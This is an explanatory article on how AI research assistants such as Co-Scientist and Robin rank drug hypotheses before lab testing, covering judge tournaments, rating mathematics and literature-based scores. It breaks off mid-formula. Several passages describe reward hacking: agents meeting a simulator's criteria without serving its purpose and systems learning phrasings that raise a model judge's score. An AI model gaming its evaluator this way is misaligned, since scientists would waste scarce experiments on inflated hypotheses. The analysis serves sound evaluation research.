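# Rewarding AI-generated scientific hypotheses when validation requires slow laboratory experiments

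## Why hypotheses are scored before they are tested

AI research assistants, mostly built on large language models, read the scientific literature and propose hypotheses for researchers to test. Two of them, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, have proposed drug treatments for leukaemia and for a common cause of blindness. Those proposals still need preclinical and clinical tests (Nature Asia, *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery*, 2026). Such systems produce hypotheses far faster than any laboratory can test them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating one more hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays roughly the same, leaving hypotheses waiting for laboratory tests. Someone must then decide which hypotheses to test first,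 usually by using an interim score, which is any number used to rank or reward a hypothesis before an experiment has tested it. This score often comes from a model judge, a language model asked to rate a hypothesis or choose the better of two.

A laboratory seeking a treatment for a new viral lung disease might use an AI research assistant to search the drugs that regulators have already approved for other conditions. If the assistant proposes 30 that might work, each with a paragraph of reasons, and the laboratory has the money and staff to test only five, it has to choose those five before it has any experimental results.

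Before any of the 30 can be tested in the lab, somebody has to state it in a form that an experiment could contradict. "Drug 17 may help by calming the immune response" is compatible with almost any result. "Drug 17, at the concentration that a normal dose produces in the blood, halves the amount of virus in human airway cells within 72 hours" is testable because it specifies the system, the dose, the measurement and the size of the effect, so a reader can tell in advance which result would count against it. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of three hypotheses from an AI system called KOSMOS, includes this step in its checklist for AI-generated claims.

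### The validation ladder

Validation means testing a hypothesis in an experiment, but the term is vague unless one says what the experiment was done on. Drug researchers usually begin with a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in a dish. Next come organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells or from a patient's sample, then animals, and then patients.

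The Assay Guidance Manual's *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, last updated in 2016, estimate the time and cost of developing a new cancer drug. They don't include an organoid step, so the time in the organoid row comes from *Immunomodulatory Natural Products in Cancer Organoid-Immune Co-Cultures*, a review that also finds cost data for organoids alone are scarce.

| Level | Work | Time | Cost |
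|---|---|---|---|
| Cell line and biochemical assays | Build a screen and run it | about 12 months | $472,500 |
| | Confirm the active compounds in further assays | about 18 months | $522,000 |
| Organoid | Test drugs on tissue from patients with metastatic colorectal cancer | within 7 weeks in 68.8% of cases | no reliable figure |
| Animal | Select the best compound, including a properly powered efficacy study | 12–15 months | $302,500 |
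| Patient, Phase I | Find a tolerable dose in 25 patients | 18 months | $1 million |
| Patient, Phase IIa | Look for efficacy in 150 patients | 24 months | $5 million |

An approved drug already has a safety record, so a repurposing project can skip much of the chemistry. The drug still has to show activity in an assay and then benefit in people.

These figures cover whole packages of work, and a single assay can be quick. Hurwitz, De and colleagues (2024), in *Why Certain Repurposed Drugs Are Unlikely to Be Effective Antivirals*, incubated infected cells for only 48 or 72 hours. Most of the time goes into the work before and after incubation. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, which describes a project to repeat published cancer experiments, reports a final cost of about $53,000 per experiment and an average of 90 weeks of laboratory work per replicated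 paper. The teams started from published methods and had peer-approved protocols for 87 experiments, but they completed only 50 of them. At $53,000 each, five tests would cost $265,000 and thirty would cost $1.59 million.

### Each level stands in for the next

A success in a dish is itself a kind of score, because researchers use it as a proxy for results at later stages of testing. *Preclinical Testing Techniques* points out that flat cell cultures lack the structure and mix of cells found in tissue and receive a constant dose of drug. Organoids restore some of that structure, but *Organoids of epithelial ovarian cancer as an emerging preclinical in vitro tool* notes that they generally lack blood vessels and immune cells. Animals have both, but researchers have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the typical patient is old and has several illnesses.

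A case from COVID-19 closely resembles the running example. The malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus in kidney cells from African green monkeys. But the literature review *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* reports that they had no effect in human airway cells, and that hydroxychloroquine did not help infected macaques. The results differed because both drugs interfere with a route into the cell that depends on acidity and the enzyme cathepsin L. Human airway cells contain little of that enzyme, and the virus enters them by another route, which the drugs do not block. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (Maziarz and Stencel, 2022) counted 168 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine under way or planned by the end of 2020.

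Drug rankings can change with the cells used to test them. Hurwitz and colleagues tested 49 drugs in monkey cells and ranked them by the peak concentration of free drug in a patient's blood divided by the concentration that halves viral growth in the dish. A high ratio means that an ordinary dose might reach an effective level. When they retested the top 20 in human cells, many were inactive. The ranking also underrated nirmatrelvir, the active ingredient of Paxlovid. Its ratio in monkey cells was 0.21, slightly below the 0.25 of the antiparasitic drug nitazoxanide, so a laboratory relying on those cells would have put nitazoxanide first. In a human intestinal cell line, nirmatrelvir's ratio was 6.8 and nitazoxanide's was 0.078. Dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, was inactive in monkey cells, but the assay measured only virus and could not detect an anti-inflammatory benefit.

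It is harder to say how many therapies are lost between animals and patients. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, collected 367 therapies from 122 reviews. Among those first tried in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% reached some human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. For therapies that reached these stages, the median times were 5, 7 and 10 years. The same study found 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people. That figure can be high despite the low approval rate because the comparison needs human results, and so covers only therapies that somebody thought worth testing in people. The 5% may not reflect only failures of the animal experiments either. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review otherwise critical of animal models, acknowledges that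 a therapy can miss approval for lack of funding or a market, even when the animal experiment was sound.

A claim that an experiment supported a hypothesis always needs to state the level at which it was tested, such as cell lines or patients. An interim score that predicts results in cell lines well may still predict little about patients.

### Fields with a fast checker

Mathematics and programming mostly avoid the problem of slow validation. A proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, often in seconds. A computer can run a program against tests, which may be incomplete but do check the program itself. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) contrasts laboratory science with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that propose code, receive feedback from an evaluator and propose again. A checker that takes ten seconds could return 17,280 results during one 48-hour incubation.

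Biology also has fast simulations. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them as filters but warn against treating them as replacements for experiments, partly because automated agents are good at finding solutions that meet a simulator's criteria but fail its purpose. They expect fields whose results can be verified computationally to advance faster than others. In practice, the laboratory with 30 drugs has to rely on a score for months, whereas a computational checker would give a result immediately.

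### What a good score is worth

The hit rate is the share of tested hypotheses that the experiment supports. The base rate is the share of all candidates that the experiment would support if all were tested. Suppose that three of the 30 drugs work and, for now, that the experiment makes no mistakes. The base rate is then 10%. Five drugs drawn at random would include 0.5 working drugs on average, and 57% of such draws would include none. A perfect score would put all three working drugs among the five, for a hit rate of 60%, the highest possible here. A hit rate is therefore of little use for judging a score unless the base rate is known.

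Real experiments do make mistakes, and then the base rate matters a second time. Maziarz and Stencel use a standard formula for the probability that a positive result is false:

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+\pi(1-\beta)}$$

Here π is the share of tested drugs that truly work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes the test, and 1−β is the chance that a working drug passes. This example uses the conventional α of 5% and a 1−β of 80%. If the laboratory picks its five drugs at random, π is 10% and about 36% of its positive results will be false. If it uses a perfect score to pick them, π is 60% and only 4% will be false. A good score therefore helps the laboratory find more working drugs and makes each positive result more believable. For COVID-19 repurposing, Maziarz and Stencel assumed far lower values of π, at most 3% in their main estimates, and concluded that false positives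 probably outnumbered true ones.

Predictive validity is the correlation between an interim score and the later experimental result. A correlation of zero means that ranking by the score is no better than shuffling the list, and a correlation of one means that the score and the result rise together in a straight line. The laboratory needs a score with high predictive validity, but it cannot measure that validity when it chooses which drugs to test. Even after the experiments, it has results for only the five drugs it tested, not for the other 25.

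### Four things a score may measure

A single score can stand for a hypothesis's plausibility, novelty, importance or truth. A hypothesis is plausible to a reader if it fits what the reader already believes, and important if much would follow from its being true. The experiment tests only whether it is true.

A hypothesis can be plausible, important or novel without being true, and it can have some of these qualities without the others. Take two invented hypotheses about the new lung disease. Hypothesis A is that an antiviral doctors already use against a related virus will halve the number of deaths. Hypothesis B is that a common heartburn tablet will shorten the cough by a day, through an effect on mucus that nobody has described. Most experts would find A more plausible, and it is also more important, but it is hardly novel, since any virologist would think of it. Now suppose that A is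 false, because the antiviral barely gets into airway cells, and that B is true. A judge asked only which is "better" could choose A for its plausibility and importance or B for its novelty and truth, and neither answer would be wrong.

Published definitions tend to combine these qualities. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) contrasts novelty with value, which covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A judging prompt in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has separate criteria for novelty, feasibility (whether the hypothesis could be measured and tested) and "probability". The prompt defines probability by how believable the hypothesis sounds and adds that a likely one "should be intuitive", so this criterion measures plausibility, although its name suggests truth. Plausibility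 and truth are presumably correlated to some extent, since existing knowledge is mostly right, but hypothesis B would score badly on this criterion, and so would many surprising discoveries.

### Sorting, steering and training

How much these confusions matter depends on how the laboratory uses the score. They do the least harm when the laboratory uses it only once, to rank the system's finished list of 30 proposals and pick the top five to test. If the score is wrong, the laboratory wastes some tests, but the hypotheses don't change.

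A score can also steer a search, in which the system rewrites its proposals, scores the new versions, keeps the higher-scoring ones and repeats. The score is then a reward, because it changes what the system produces next. Shahhosseini and colleagues class this as search at inference time, since the model stays fixed, and note that correctness then depends on strong evaluation signals. Ding describes a risk of this approach in protein design, where BindCraft uses the structure predictor AlphaFold2 both to generate designs and to filter them. Designs can become tuned to what AlphaFold2 scores highly, and a higher computed score need not mean a better result in the laboratory.

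A score overstates the quality of the winning hypothesis more when it guides a search through many candidates than when it sorts a few. In a simple model, each hypothesis's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On average, error accounts for about 1.4 units of the winner's score among 30 candidates and 2.3 units among 1,000. The winner's true quality rises by the same amount, so the larger search still finds better hypotheses, even though their scores are more inflated. The model is optimistic, however, because it treats errors as random. A system that rewrites its own text can learn which phrasings raise the score, and a confident sentence about mechanism is easier to add than a correct mechanism.

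The use that relies most on the scores is training the model that writes the hypotheses. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers often do this with a reward model, which is trained on past ratings or results to score new outputs. An error in the score then affects not only the 30 drugs but also what the system proposes for the next disease. With enough training, either kind of reward can produce overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The "probability" criterion above comes from a prompt for training a reward model, and a model trained on that criterion alone would drift towards writing hypotheses like A.

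## How model judges and tournaments rank hypotheses

Co-Scientist and Robin both rank hypotheses by tournament. A model judge reads two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a formula turns the choices into a tournament rating for each hypothesis. Comparing pairs is more practical than scoring each hypothesis separately because a judge that scores 30 proposals out of ten may give most of them an eight, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

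Robin uses its ratings to sort a finished list of hypotheses, while Co-Scientist also uses its ratings to guide its search, so they serve as a reward. *Nature* published accounts of both systems on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that both teams intend a scientist to stay involved.

### Co-Scientist's six agents

Co-Scientist runs on Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. Google's team first described the design in February 2025, and *Nature* published the article, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026). A scientist types in a research goal, such as finding an approved drug that stops a new lung virus, and a supervisor program divides the work among six agents. Each agent is the language model running with its own prompt and tools. *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) groups the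 agents' work into three phases: generating, debating and evolving ideas.

The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. The reflection agent then reviews them like a journal referee. It starts with a quick review to remove obvious failures. In later reviews, it searches for published evidence or breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes checking claims against scientific databases.

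The ranking agent runs the tournament among the surviving hypotheses. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can spot near-duplicates and choose sensible pairs to compare.

The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining highly rated ones, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. It leaves the originals in place, and each new version has to win its own matches, which protects a good hypothesis from a bad rewrite.

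Finally, the meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises the recurring criticisms. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, which changes what the model writes without retraining it. If drug proposals keep losing matches because they give no dose, the summary will mention missing doses and later proposals will include them. Some of those doses will be well founded, but others may be included only because the judge criticised their absence.

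### How a match works

The 2025 design compares highly rated hypotheses through a simulated debate, in which one model is told to play a panel of experts with no initial preference for either hypothesis. The prompt includes the research goal, the scientist's criteria, the two hypotheses and the reflection agent's review of each. The panel summarises both hypotheses, raises questions and looks for weaknesses, usually over three to five turns and never more than ten. It considers whether each hypothesis is likely to be correct, useful, specific and new, then gives the number of the better one. For lower-rated hypotheses, the model makes the comparison in a single step, which takes less computation.

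The ranking agent compares only some pairs of hypotheses. It favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives newer and higher-rated ones more matches. This saves computing time because most of the effort goes to the hypotheses that a scientist might test.

In a simulated debate between experts, one model writes every part. If the model wrongly assumes that a drug reaches the lungs in useful amounts, every simulated expert may make the same mistake. The debate can still produce an objection that a quick comparison would miss, but it isn't equivalent to consulting several experts who learned different things.

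### Robin's two tournaments

The Robin system starts with only the name of a disease. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the second *Nature* article, describes its use on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them.

Robin first wrote general questions about the disease and passed them to Crow, an agent that produces short literature reviews. Robin then drew on 151 papers to propose ten disease mechanisms, each with a cell experiment that could test drugs against it. Crow wrote a report on each experiment, and the judge compared all 45 possible pairs of reports.

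The winning experiment measured phagocytosis, in which cells engulf material, in the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells at the back of the eye clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin then looked only for drugs that would increase phagocytosis. The first tournament was small, but a mistake in it would have affected every drug Robin considered afterward, and comparing those drugs with each other could not have corrected it.

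For the second tournament, Robin drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a longer report on each drug, covering its history, mechanism, expected effect in the experiment, strengths and weaknesses. Robin compares every pair when it has 25 or fewer hypotheses, which make at most 300 pairs. When it has more, it picks 300 pairs at random. The 30 drugs made 435 possible pairs, so Robin compared 300 of them, and each drug had 20 matches on average. The researchers then tested five of the top-ranked drugs in the laboratory, as the laboratory in the running example must do.

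### What Robin's judge looks for

Experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and the team gave the experts' choices to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which wrote the drug judge's prompt to reproduce those preferences. Under this prompt, the judge must choose the drug most likely both to succeed in the experiment and to become a workable therapy. The prompt also lists five criteria, which the last column of the table below compares with what an experiment in a dish can show.

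| Criterion | What the prompt favours | Bearing on the result in a dish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (highest priority) | Relevant existing data, especially from animals or patients; known failures count heavily against a drug | Indirect: earlier results may or may not carry over |
| Mechanism | A clear, specific and plausible route to the core of the disease | Direct, if the proposed mechanism is right |
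| Safety (high priority) | An established clinical safety record | Small, unless the drug harms the cells |
| Feasibility and delivery | A sound experimental plan and a drug that can reach the target tissue | Delivery has none, because researchers add the drug straight to the cells |
| Novelty | A new approach, but only with plausible science and reasonable safety | None |

A rating that combines all five does not predict the result of the cell experiment, though a drug developer would have good reason to care about each of them. A safe, well-studied drug can outrank one that would have worked better in the experiment. This prompt explicitly covers two of the four qualities that a score may measure, plausibility and novelty, and it covers truth only through the evidence.

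Robin's prompts also conflict. The prompt for background searches specifies compounds that are new to the disease, ideally with targets that earlier studies have not tested, but the judge's first criterion rewards existing data, especially on that disease. A proposal therefore does best if it is fairly new to the disease but already has some supporting data. Y-27632, one of the five drugs tested in the laboratory, met both conditions because Robin's search had found a single paper showing that it increased phagocytosis in weakly phagocytic retinal cells.

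Crow's experiment reports are also written partly to persuade, since its instructions call for "a compelling argument" that the chosen part of the disease is central to it. The judge of those reports is told to ignore persuasive wording, which may help, but it still learns about the evidence mainly from Crow's report. The prompt for judging drugs does not include that warning.

### Elo ratings

Co-Scientist turns its matches into ratings with the Elo method, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. The method first predicts each result from the two current ratings. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is

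$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Only the difference matters.

After the match, the method moves both ratings towards the result:

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ scales the rating change. Suppose A has 1,400 points, B has 1,200 and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. A's expected score is 0.76, so if A wins, it gains only 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 8 points. If B wins, A loses about 24 points. B always gains what A loses, so the new ratings are roughly 1,376 and 1,224.

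Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1,200. Early luck can matter because newer and higher-rated hypotheses get more of the matches. A hypothesis strong enough to win 64% of its matches against average opponents will still lose its first two about 13% of the time. With $K$ at 32, those losses lower its rating to about 1,169, and the error may be slow to correct if most matches then go to other hypotheses.

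The preference for similar pairs has a sounder statistical basis, at least when similar hypotheses are also close in strength, because a match is most informative when its result is hard to predict. The usual measure of how much information a match gives about the gap in strength is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one side's chance of winning. This is three times as high for a match between equals as for one where one side is rated 400 points higher.

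Elo ratings never settle completely while $K$ stays fixed, because each new match moves them. In a large pool of equally good hypotheses with $K$ at 32, a rating will typically fall about 50 points above or below its proper value, however long the tournament runs, so a 50-point lead may be due to chance.

### Bradley-Terry ratings

Robin fits all its matches together, using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each hypothesis $i$ a strength $\theta_i$. The chance that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

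$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is the Elo curve on a different scale, on which one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. If $w_{ij}$ counts the matches that $i$ won against $j$, then the likelihood, meaning the probability that the model gives to the whole set of results, is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i<j}p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}(1-p_{ij})^{\,w_{ji}}$$

A program searches for the strengths that maximize $L$. The order of the matches does not affect the result, whereas Elo ratings can change if the same match results are processed in a different order.

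The model can also estimate the odds for pairs the judge hasn't compared, so Robin can skip 135 of its 435 pairs. Suppose drug A beats drug B in three matches out of four, and B beats drug C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and the model multiplies them to give A 9 to 1 odds of beating C, or a 90% chance.

That step assumes that a single scale explains all the choices. A judge with five criteria may violate this assumption by choosing drug A over B for evidence, B over C for safety and C over A for mechanism. If the judge made each choice once, the ranking model would give all three drugs the same strength, which would hide the disagreement between the criteria. A drug that wins every match also has no finite best estimate of strength, because a higher value always fits its record slightly better. The software therefore has to impose a limit.

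### What more matches cannot remove

A judge may choose differently when it sees the same pair again. Ghareeb and colleagues found that Robin's judge repeated its choice in 88% of identical comparisons, while the human experts repeated theirs in 61%. If a judge gives its usual answer with the same probability $p$ every time, two answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Under this simple assumption, the model gave its usual answer about 94% of the time and the experts gave theirs about 73% of the time.

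More matches average out this randomness, but they don't correct an error that recurs in every match, and the design of both systems makes such errors likely. Falcon writes one report on each drug, so a misread paper in that report can help or hurt the drug in all of its 20 or so matches. Co-Scientist likewise reuses a hypothesis's review in its debates. A large literature, a long safety record or a confident style could also sway either system's judge in every match.

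To see where the ratings end up, let $q_i$ be the quality that the laboratory cares about and $b_i$ the bias that goes with hypothesis $i$. Suppose the judge chooses according to their sum:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\big((q_i+b_i)-(q_j+b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

As the matches between $i$ and $j$ accumulate, the share that $i$ wins approaches this probability; call it $p$. If the Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability $\hat p$, its average log-likelihood per match is

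$$p\log\hat p+(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

This expression is largest when $\hat p=p$. The model's prediction is $\hat p=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, and $\sigma$ gives each difference its own probability, so the two differences must match:

$$\theta_i-\theta_j=(q_i-q_j)+(b_i-b_j)$$

The same holds across the whole tournament, as long as chains of matches connect all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis's rating therefore converges to its quality plus its bias, apart from a constant that all hypotheses share. The match results can't separate quality from bias, because a drug with quality 1 and bias 0 has the same record as one with quality 0 and bias 1.

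In the previous section's example, hypothesis A is a plausible antiviral that doesn't work, and B is a heartburn tablet that does. If A has a quality of 0 and B has a quality of 0.8, but the judge's bias toward familiar mechanisms adds 1.2 to A, the judge will prefer A about 60% of the time. B then has a 40% chance of winning a single match but only about a 2% chance of winning most of 101 matches, so the extra matches make the wrong answer look more certain.

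The loss of predictive validity is also easy to calculate. Suppose that quality and bias are independent and vary equally, each with a standard deviation of one. For evenly matched hypotheses, random error adds a variance of roughly $4/n$ after $n$ matches each, so the correlation between rating and quality is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+4/n}}$$

The correlation is 0.58 with four matches per hypothesis and 0.67 with 20, Robin's average. A full set of 29 would raise it only to 0.68, and unlimited matches would raise it to 0.71. Under these assumptions, a laboratory would gain almost nothing by running the 135 comparisons missing from Robin's tournament. It would do better to look for errors in the reports or add a judge with different biases, since averaging across judges does not remove a bias they share.

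### The order of the two hypotheses

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever hypothesis comes first, or second, in the prompt. It depends on the order of the hypotheses rather than their content, so it is easier to deal with. If coming first adds 0.5 to a hypothesis's score on the Bradley-Terry scale, the judge picks the first of two equal hypotheses 62% of the time.

If the system chooses the order at random, each hypothesis gets the advantage of going first about half the time, and the effect only adds noise. But if it always put the newer hypothesis second, new ideas would have a handicap equivalent to about 87 Elo points against older ones, and more matches would not remove it.

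The standard remedy for position bias is to run each match in both orders and average the results. Two equal hypotheses then each win 50% of the time on average. Averaging also slightly shrinks real differences, so a hypothesis that would win 73% of matches without position bias wins 72%. Running both orders doubles the number of model calls. Google's team intended Co-Scientist's longer debates partly to reduce order effects, but a debate still has to present one hypothesis first, so swapping the order is still worthwhile.

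Robin's judge was 88% consistent when it saw the same pair of hypotheses twice, but this doesn't show whether it has a position bias. If the order was the same both times, a judge that always chose the first hypothesis would be 100% consistent. To detect the bias, a team has to test whether the judge changes its choice more often when the order is swapped than when it stays the same.

### Ratings from separate tournaments

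Suppose the laboratory runs one tournament for antivirals and another for drugs that calm the immune system. The best antiviral finishes with 1,400 points and the best immune drug with 1,300. The antiviral's higher rating is not a reason to test it first, because the two drugs were rated in separate tournaments.

Both methods use only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 to every rating in a tournament would not change any of its predictions, so the results don't determine the zero point. In each Elo match, one hypothesis gains as many points as the other loses. If all start at 1,200, the average stays at 1,200, whether the pool consists of excellent drugs or useless ones. The antiviral's rating of 1,400 shows only that it did well against the other antivirals.

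Shared anchors solve this problem. An anchor is a hypothesis that enters both tournaments in identical form. Suppose an anchor drug is rated 1,250 among the antivirals and 1,100 among the immune drugs. The second pool was tougher by 150 points, so the best immune drug's 1,300 corresponds to 1,450 on the antivirals' scale, which puts it in the lead. Correcting with only one anchor is unreliable because its ratings are noisy. Several anchors would be better, or a set of direct matches between the two pools, followed by a single Bradley-Terry fit to all the results.

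The judge and its prompt must also stay the same. A less consistent judge produces win rates closer to 50%, which narrows the gaps between ratings, so a 200-point lead under one judge may correspond to a 100-point lead under another. Changing the prompt can alter what the ratings measure, which anchors cannot correct.

This difficulty can also arise within a single tournament. Co-Scientist prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses, so antiviral hypotheses will mostly be compared with each other. If two groups of hypotheses were never matched against each other, their ratings would appear in one list but would not be comparable. A few matches between the groups are enough to put the ratings on a common scale, but the comparison between groups then depends on those few results.

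### Rising ratings over 203 research goals

Google's team examined Co-Scientist's ratings across 203 research goals users had entered. They divided each run into ten periods and tracked the best rating and the average of the ten best ratings. Both tended to rise, which the team took as a sign that the system improves its hypotheses as it spends more computing time.

Part of such a rise can come from the rating system itself, depending on when one reads the ratings. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, so the best rating is also 1,200 at first. Matches then spread the ratings out. In a pool of 100 equally good hypotheses with $K$ at 32, chance alone would eventually put the leader near 1,330 and the average of the top ten near 1,290. A chart of the leader's rating over time would climb by about 130 points even though no hypothesis was better than another.

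Reading all the ratings at the end of the run avoids most of this problem, because early and late hypotheses have then competed on one scale. If the late ones still rate higher by more than the noise, the judge tends to prefer them. The average over 203 goals can show whether ratings tend to rise within a run, but not how high they are in absolute terms, because each goal has a separate tournament with no anchors to put the ratings on a common scale. A final rating of 1,500 for a cancer question therefore can't be compared with one of 1,400 for a question about bacteria.

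Even a real rise in ratings is a rise in the sum of quality, $q$, and judge bias, $b$. Co-Scientist's evolution agent builds on hypotheses that the judge preferred, and its meta-review agent passes the judge's recurring criticisms to the agents that write new ones. This loop can raise $q$ by correcting mistakes and $b$ by producing text that suits the judge, and either would produce the same rating curve. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the tournament. The Co-Scientist team looked for some by comparing ratings with correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by asking experts to rate a smaller set of outputs.

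## Scoring by literature, model confidence and reanalysis of existing data

A tournament cannot separate a hypothesis's quality from the judge's bias, so a laboratory may want a score that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. It can check how much of a hypothesis the published literature supports, measure the probability a language model assigns to its wording, or test it on existing data. These scores are all interim because no new experiment has tested the hypothesis.

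### Checking claims against published papers

A literature-consistency score is the share of a hypothesis's claims that published work supports. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, describe a program called KnowHD that computes one. A language model first splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. For each claim, the program searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and keeps the papers whose wording matches best. A model then decides whether those papers together fully support the claim. The program can also use a knowledge graph, which is a database of relations such as "this chemical raises the activity of that gene". If $C(h)$ is the set of claims in hypothesis $h$, the score is

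$$\text{groundedness}(h)=\frac{1}{|C(h)|}\sum_{p\in C(h)}\mathbf{1}[\text{context}(p)\models p]$$

Here context(p) is the evidence the search retrieved for claim $p$, and the bracket equals 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

A literature check can catch invented support and cast doubt on mechanisms that a rubric might reward. *HypoKG* (2026) used five criteria drawn from experts to score 13,200 hypotheses that six language models wrote to link enzymes to rare diseases. Models given only the enzyme and the disease often scored highest, although their hypotheses were less grounded in the evidence. When models were also given the known biochemical path between the two, their hypotheses agreed better with known mechanisms.

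The formula itself has two weaknesses. It gives zero both to a claim that ten papers contradict and to a claim that nobody has studied, though a laboratory should treat those cases very differently. It also weights all claims equally. Hypothesis A, the plausible antiviral that doesn't work, might consist of four claims, three of them well supported. It would score 0.75 even though it fails because the fourth claim, that the drug gets into airway cells, is false. Hypothesis B, the heartburn tablet that does work, might score 0.25 because nobody has described its effect on mucus.

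Xiong and colleagues tested models on 2,024 questions about how a gene relates to a chemical, a disease or another gene. The relations came from papers published from 2024 on, while the searches covered only papers from before 2023. GPT-4o did best, answering 62% correctly from memory and 67% when it also had the knowledge graph and the literature. The groundedness score helped identify the correct answers. But a relation counted as true only if several later papers reported it, and as absent if the database had no record of it. A model that predicted a real but unpublished relation would be marked wrong, so the benchmark rewards agreement with the future literature, which has many of the same gaps as the past literature.

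### Missing results and repeated mistakes

Unpublished negative results make useless drugs look better. If 20 laboratories test a useless drug, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, on average one will get a positive result and 19 will not. If that one publishes but only two of the others do, a search will find one paper in favour and two against, instead of one in favour and 19 against. A score based only on supporting papers may give the drug full credit because of that one paper.

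Asking for several supporting papers, as the benchmark does, protects against isolated errors but not shared ones. If three papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 1%. If all three rely on one measurement that has a 20% chance of being wrong, that chance is still 20%. Papers can also be right about what they measured but support too broad a claim. Any number of studies showing that chloroquine stops the COVID-19 virus in monkey kidney cells would support the claim that it stops the virus "in cells", without revealing that it fails in human airway cells.

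If a hypothesis is scored only against the published literature, one that contradicts the literature scores badly whether or not it is true. If the literature is right on 90% of questions, this penalty is sensible on average. But the 10% of contrary hypotheses that are right score as low as the rest, and a laboratory would most like to find those. Searching more papers won't distinguish them, because the literature is wrong on those questions.

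### How well agents summarise the evidence

Even a complete and honestly reported literature would be of little use to a system that misreads it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately agents draw conclusions from studies. Its benchmark, SciConBench, has about 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which medical researchers collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. For each question, an agent searches the web and writes its own conclusion, which the benchmark breaks into single facts and compares with the review.

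The comparison distinguishes contradiction from missing support. If a share $s$ of the agent's facts have support in the review and a share $c$ contradict it, the agent's factual precision is

$$s\,(1-c)$$

Factual recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An agent could score well by finding the Cochrane review online, so the team also ran a "clean-room" version that removes the review and anything published after it from the search results.

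Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. The best, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 with the open web and 0.337 in the clean room. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411 in the clean room. The reviewers' own conclusions, put through the same procedure, scored about 0.95. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the agents' conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

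Some of the statements that kept the agent's F1 at 0.337 may be true, because a true statement that the review doesn't mention also lowers precision. The clean room also blocks any web page containing the word "Cochrane", which probably removes some studies that only cite Cochrane's methods, so part of the drop may come from lost evidence. These two problems don't explain the contradictions as easily. When the team read 20 of the agents' logs, they found errors of synthesis in 18 and errors of search or source selection in six. The agents overstated very uncertain evidence and gave effect sizes that none of their sources contained. Across the wider set of results, models often reversed the direction of a treatment's effect. In a literature-consistency score, that mistake would make evidence against a drug count as evidence for it.

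### How probable a model finds the hypothesis

When a language model is trained on scientific text, its word predictions reflect much of the literature. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, use those predictions to score hypotheses. They give the model a summary of earlier work and a research question, followed by a candidate hypothesis, and measure how well the model predicts the hypothesis's text, without ever asking it to rate the hypothesis.

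Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position $t$, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a number $z_t[v]$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next, its negative log-likelihood is

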